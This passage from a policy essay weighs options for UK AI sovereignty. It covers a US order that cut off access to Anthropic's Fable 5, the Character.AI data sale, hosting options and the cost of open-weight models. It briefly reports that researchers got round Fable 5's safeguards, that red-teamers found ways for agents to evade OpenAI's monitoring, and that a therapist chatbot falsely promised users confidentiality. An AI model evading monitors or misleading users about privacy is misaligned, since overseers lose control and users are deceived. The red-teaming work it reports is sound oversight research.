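Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either version. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both versions off for everyone but kept its older models running.

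The government acted after Amazon researchers got round Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify flaws in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but outsiders couldn't compare its account with the government's. The government had not published the order or its reasons when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* appeared.

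The order also stretched the law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had advised companies since 2009 that using software over the internet did not count as an export, but now treated access to a model as one. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. If the department's interpretation stands, any AI service an American company sells abroad could face the same treatment.

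Britain had no special protection as an ally. The UK and the EU both asked for exemptions, but the Trump administration would not heed the British request, according to reports cited in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (Chandler, 2026). The ban also shut out cyber defenders in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

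In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its partners abroad.

The damage to most customers was small because they had been using Fable 5 for only three days when it disappeared, and they could go back to an older model. A council that had spent two years redesigning its services around a model would have been much worse off, especially if the order had covered every model the company sold. The order applied to people rather than places, so a British hospital would have lost Fable 5 even if the model had been running in a British data centre.

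### The bankruptcy sale of Character.AI

Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and offered its models, training data and users' private conversations for sale or licence, according to Jones (2026) in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. The conversations included chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that one bidder was formed a day before its bid, and that its $10 million deal put no privacy limits on the buyer.

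The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, saying the company had promised users never to sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). Consumer groups had also tested a chatbot on the service that posed as a therapist, and it told them that anything they shared would stay "just between you and me".

Jones wanted the court to pause the sale of the models as well as the chats, because the company might have had no right to collect some of the data used to train them. Deleting the chats wouldn't solve that problem, since a model keeps what it learned in training.

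*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026) reports a winning bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Adults' data, including their conversations, will go to a buyer they didn't choose. The sale excludes the accounts and data of under-18s, an exception that the attorneys general probably helped to secure.

Character.AI collected the chats for its own service, whereas a supplier that processes a hospital's records has no legal right to sell them. But if the supplier goes bankrupt, it may have nobody left to delete files or answer questions. The hospital is safer if it keeps its own copy of the records and holds the encryption keys to any other copies.

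Large developers could fail too. In the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), security researchers Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski warn that some frontier companies depend on huge continuing investment.

### AI companies that run their own models

The leading companies have the best models, and they can fix them quickly because they run them centrally. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Every customer got the filter at once. The same central control lets a company cut off both attackers and hospitals, so a buyer can't have the protection without the risk.

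These companies may be easier to replace than Palantir if the buyer prepares. Mary Mesaglio, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner, advises organisations to design systems that can work with any model, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. But because the strongest models all come from American companies, switching between them protects a buyer against one company's failure or price rises, not against a US government order.

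Safety measures can also conflict with confidentiality. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. This makes the model harder to misuse, but if a hospital sent it clinical notes, Anthropic would also be holding patients' details.

Regulators are starting to require outside audits. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have also agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). That agreement is voluntary, and the companies choose their own auditors.

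A good audit can find things a company hasn't noticed or hasn't disclosed. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes how two researchers from the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. Byrne had no comparable way to test what NHS England told her about Palantir's engineers. But METR needed OpenAI's cooperation, which a company with more to hide could refuse.

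A company's principles can also affect how reliable it is as a supplier. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the Pentagon declared it a "supply chain risk". A federal judge later found that the government's measures seemed designed to punish the company. Just Security reports speculation that the June order continued the dispute. If so, Anthropic's customers lost a service partly because the company had refused the kind of work that critics condemn Palantir for doing. But OpenAI also had to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model, so the evidence is mixed.

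### "Sovereign" hosting from foreign cloud companies

Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer European customers "sovereign" cloud services, which guarantee that their data will stay in European data centres. The three companies have almost two thirds of the world's cloud market, according to a July 2026 briefing from the House of Lords Library. A public body that buys from them gets experienced security staff and as much computing power as it needs. Amazon already stores the FDP's data in the UK under this kind of arrangement.

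The guarantee about where data is stored doesn't stop a foreign government from demanding it. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can require American companies to hand over data they hold abroad. In June 2025, the legal director of Microsoft France told French senators under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent. Civo, a British cloud company that competes with Microsoft, says the law doesn't require companies to tell customers about these demands.

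The UK government is less worried. In a letter to the MP Chi Onwurah, Narayan (2026), then the minister for AI, wrote that officials had assessed American access laws, including the CLOUD Act, before approving transfers of personal data to certain US companies. But a month earlier another minister, Ian Murray, had told Parliament that his department had made no central assessment of what the Act meant for the government's own data.

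Encryption solves part of the problem. If a hospital encrypts its stored records and keeps the key, the cloud company can hand over only unreadable files. AI makes this harder because a model normally needs unencrypted text to produce a summary, so the records are readable, at least briefly, on the host's machines.

A foreign host can also withdraw service. After the US sanctioned Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, he lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never suspended services to the court itself. Kimberley Prost, a Canadian judge at the court, reportedly lost her Google and Amazon accounts. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on privacy and free speech, thinks these cases show that Washington could shut down British public services. Matthias Bauer of the European Centre for International Political Economy is highly sceptical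 that it would. The June order weakens his case a little because it cut off US allies, though only from two new models and for 19 days.

### Domestic firms

British courts, regulators and MPs can deal with a British company directly, and no foreign government can order it to stop serving British hospitals. The UK government set up a £500 million fund, Sovereign AI, to support such firms. Its first equity investment was in the AI infrastructure company Callosum, according to the government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan*. Another British start-up, Cosine, is working on what RCR Wireless' *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026) calls "sovereign frontier models". But no British-owned company yet sells a model that competes with the best American ones. France has come closer with Mistral, which released the weights of a trillion-parameter model in October 2026.

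A domestic firm can later be sold to a foreign owner. Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026) names DeepMind as one of Britain's great successes, but Google now owns the company. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee warned in 2025 that Britain could become an "incubator economy", whose young companies grow abroad. Ministers can use the National Security and Investment Act to stop a sale, but this doesn't help if the company can't raise enough money at home, because it may then fail and someone would have to buy its assets.

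British government support does not guarantee openness either. Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns on children's rights online, wrote in April 2026 that some of the firms receiving public money or computing time were based in Silicon Valley and would not disclose whether their training data complied with UK copyright law. Ministers say companies must follow the law while doing the work the government supports. A patient who asked how a "sovereign" model was trained to read medical notes might learn no more than they would from an American company.

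### Publicly owned computers

Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, has more than 5,000 specialised Nvidia chips and gives computing time to researchers. The government plans to spend another £750 million on a machine that combines several types of chip, with £400 million of that going to specialised ones. The government has no shareholders, can't go bankrupt in the way Character.AI did, and gains nothing by selling what it holds.

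A public owner can still use data for other purposes. The NHS traced thousands of patients for law enforcement agencies before the FDP was planned. Public owners also make mistakes and describe them badly, as HSCIC did with the objections it failed to apply. People can question a public body through Parliament and freedom of information requests, but Partridge's review of hospital data shows that this achieves little when nobody knows what to ask.

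The bigger limitation is that owning the computers does not guarantee access to a model. Public ownership of the machines in Bristol would not have kept Fable 5 running in June, because Anthropic had not put the model there. The chips are also American, so the US government could stop the UK from buying replacements, although disabling chips already installed would be much harder than cutting off an online service.

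British ministers can also withdraw public funding. The government that took office in 2024 shelved plans for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, then revived them the following year. It puts its investment in sovereign AI at £1.6 billion over several years, while the largest American technology companies have together budgeted more than 300 times as much for capital spending in 2026 alone. Public computers can run good models for hospitals and help universities test them, but they can't train one that competes with the leading models.

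### Open-weight models run by public bodies

Some developers publish their models' weights. A hospital could install one of these on its own machines and use it to draft discharge letters without sending patients' details elsewhere, much as OpenSAFELY analyses GP records without moving them.

This option does best on both of the year's tests. No government or company could have switched off a downloaded copy in June. Because the developer never receives hospital data, it can't use the data or pass it to a buyer if it goes bankrupt.

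But the hospital has to secure the machines, install updates and notice when the model makes mistakes, which a developer would otherwise do. If someone finds a way round the model's safeguards, the developer can't repair every copy at once as Anthropic did. However, outsiders can test an open-weight model as often as they like.

The strongest open-weight models are also Chinese, so a government that chose one to avoid American control would be relying on a builder that many people trust even less. Running the model offline prevents the builder from seeing the data, but it does not correct bad training. Woodward and Rogoyski also point out that the US has reportedly considered restricting Chinese open models at home, and that if it asked allies to do the same, it would control both their main supply of AI and their fallback.

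### What a weaker model costs

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated both gaps from benchmark scores.

For most public services, being three months behind the best closed models matters little. The tender for the next FDP contract alone should take 18 months. A hospital that uses Kimi today has roughly what the best closed models offered in September, and those can draft a discharge letter.

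A delay can hide a large difference on difficult tasks, though. Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026). Ergo cost a tenth as much to run.

Suppose the closed model costs £1 per task and the open one 10p, and a member of staff has to correct each failure at a cost of £20. The average cost per task is then:

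Closed model: £1 + 0.15 × £20 = £4.00

Open model: £0.10 + 0.35 × £20 = £7.10

The cheaper model costs more overall once failures are corrected, and would save money only if correcting each one cost less than £4.50. The gap would be narrower for easy tasks, where both models rarely fail, so a public body needs to test them on its own work before it estimates what independence costs. Errors can also harm people, and a patient who gets the wrong dose because of a badly drafted letter does not benefit from the hospital's choice of a more trusted builder.

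A delay is most dangerous in cybersecurity, because attackers can use the latest models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that the gap there is about twice Raschka's figure for Kimi. Woodward and Rogoyski still think a country with limited money should spend it on basic security before trying to train an advanced model, because the attacks they reviewed exploited old weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords.

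### An international consortium

Several countries could pay for computers and models together. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) recommends this because many countries have the same needs and the same worries about their suppliers, and dismisses attempts at national self-sufficiency as "hopeless". Sharing a system would prevent any one company from selling it and make it hard for any one government to turn it off.

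Europe's satellite navigation system, Galileo, is a precedent. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that Europe built it partly because the US might one day deny Europe access to GPS. But Galileo also shows the weakness of a consortium, because Britain helped pay for the system and then lost access to its secure government signal when it left the EU.

No consortium of countries runs a frontier model today. The closest arrangement is EuroHPC, through which the EU and other participating countries buy supercomputers together. The UK joined its research programme in 2024 but does not help buy the machines. Building a frontier model would take more money and much faster decisions than buying supercomputers, and members would have to agree on what the model should refuse to do. The people affected would also find it harder to object. A patient who disliked Palantir could write to an MP whose committee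 could summon ministers, but no national parliament could question every member of a consortium.

### How the options compare

| Option | Who could switch it off or demand data | What a sale would change | Other uses for the data | Ease of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company running its own model | The company and its home government | Any promise not in the contract | Product development, detecting misuse | Fairly easy if rivals sell similar models |
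| Foreign "sovereign" cloud | The company and its home government | Any promise not in the contract | Few, if the contract forbids them | Hard once systems depend on the company's tools |
| Domestic firm | The company and the UK government | Possibly which country controls it | Product development | Hard while there are few rivals |
| Public computer | Ministers, through its budget | Nothing unless ministers privatise it | Other parts of the state | Hard, because there are few |
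| Open-weight model on the buyer's machines | The buyer | Nothing for existing copies | None for the developer | Easy |
| International consortium | Its members | Little, but a member could leave | Members' own agencies | Hard |

The table leaves out whether the people affected can object, because that depends mostly on the organization that buys the system. A hospital, for example, could let patients ask for a letter written by a person, whichever model it used. The table also leaves out outside checks, which are possible under every option but not guaranteed by any.

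### What the UK government wants

Ministers have not adopted an overall strategy for digital sovereignty. They want "sovereign capability" in selected technologies, including AI and semiconductors, but do not mean self-sufficiency. In February 2026 Narayan defined AI sovereignty as having enough "strategic leverage" to keep access to what the country needs. The first step he described was securing enough essentials such as chips, followed by buying from a wider range of suppliers and eventually building British products. He also wrote in his letter to Onwurah that departments choose suppliers on value for money, security and effective delivery. He did not list public trust, which was also missing from the criteria in the FDP procurement.

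After the June order, Baroness Kidron asked in the Lords whether dependence on American companies had made Britain vulnerable. Baroness Lloyd answered for the government that it was building technologies "that no one else can do without". Such technologies would give Britain bargaining power, because countries that needed its chip designs would have a reason not to cut it off. That might work in a trade dispute, but the June order came from a three-day security scare and applied to every country, regardless of what it had to trade.

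Many critics think the government has no real plan. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned in July that Britain might not be able to count "even on its allies" (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026). Onwurah, the committee's chair, wanted a realistic plan for critical areas (Computer Weekly). The government's own scientific advisers, the Council for Science and Technology, also urged ministers to write an AI sovereignty plan and warned that the country could become merely a "high-value AI customer" (Daws, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*, 2026). The council asked for investment in public trust, skills and data as well (EconoTimes, *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan*, 2026).

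The University of Cambridge's *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025) warns that investment in computers and research could lead to "managed dependence" because it isn't connected to what the public sector buys. The think tank IPPR's *Locked in* (November 2026) treats some dependence on American frontier models as unavoidable and recommends managing it together with other middle-sized countries. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts, and to run frontier models on local machines. Running them locally would depend on those guarantees, since an American company could hardly install its best model in Britain if Washington forbade it.

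Amanda Brock, who leads the open-technology industry body OpenUK, thinks the debate puts too much weight on nationality. She argues that governments should open technology up instead of "policing where it's from", because almost all commercial software already relies on code from around the world. Her argument is persuasive for software that buyers can copy and change, but less so for a closed model, which they can use only while the company and its government allow it.

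### Separating the builder, the host and the auditor

An organisation that builds a system, runs it and reports on its safety can hide a mistake at each stage. If different organisations do these jobs, each has some reason to notice the others' failures, and a buyer can replace one and keep the others. The FDP has a separate builder and host, but NHS England checks the access logs itself and wrote the assessment that turned out to be wrong.

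The June episode somewhat supports the idea. Amazon sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, and its researchers found the flaw in Fable 5. But Amazon also sells its own models, so it could gain from a rival's embarrassment. An auditor should not compete with the developer or earn money from the system.

The auditor also needs the right to inspect the system and publish its findings, and an income that doesn't depend on the builder's approval. A regulator could appoint the auditor and charge the builder, so that the builder couldn't look for a more lenient one. DeepMind's review panel was free to publish but had no independent income.

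Having different organisations build, host and audit AI infrastructure has drawbacks. More people handle sensitive data, and when something goes wrong each organisation can blame the others. Separation also gives little protection if one government controls all the organisations. According to IPPR, the US has asked AI companies to hold back new models from the UK AI Security Institute, the public body that tests them for Britain. An auditor abroad can therefore be completely independent of the builder but have no access to the models.

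A hospital that wanted AI to draft its discharge letters could combine several of the options. It could use the best closed model through software that also works with other models, and remove names and NHS numbers before sending anything. It could also keep an open-weight model on a computer in the UK and test it on real tasks every few months. Its contracts could require suppliers to delete its data if they failed or changed owner, and give an independent auditor access to both systems. If the hospital had been using Fable 5 on 12 June, its staff would have switched to the weaker open-weight model that evening and corrected more letters until July. A team defending the hospital's network would have struggled more, because its fallback model would have been months behind.
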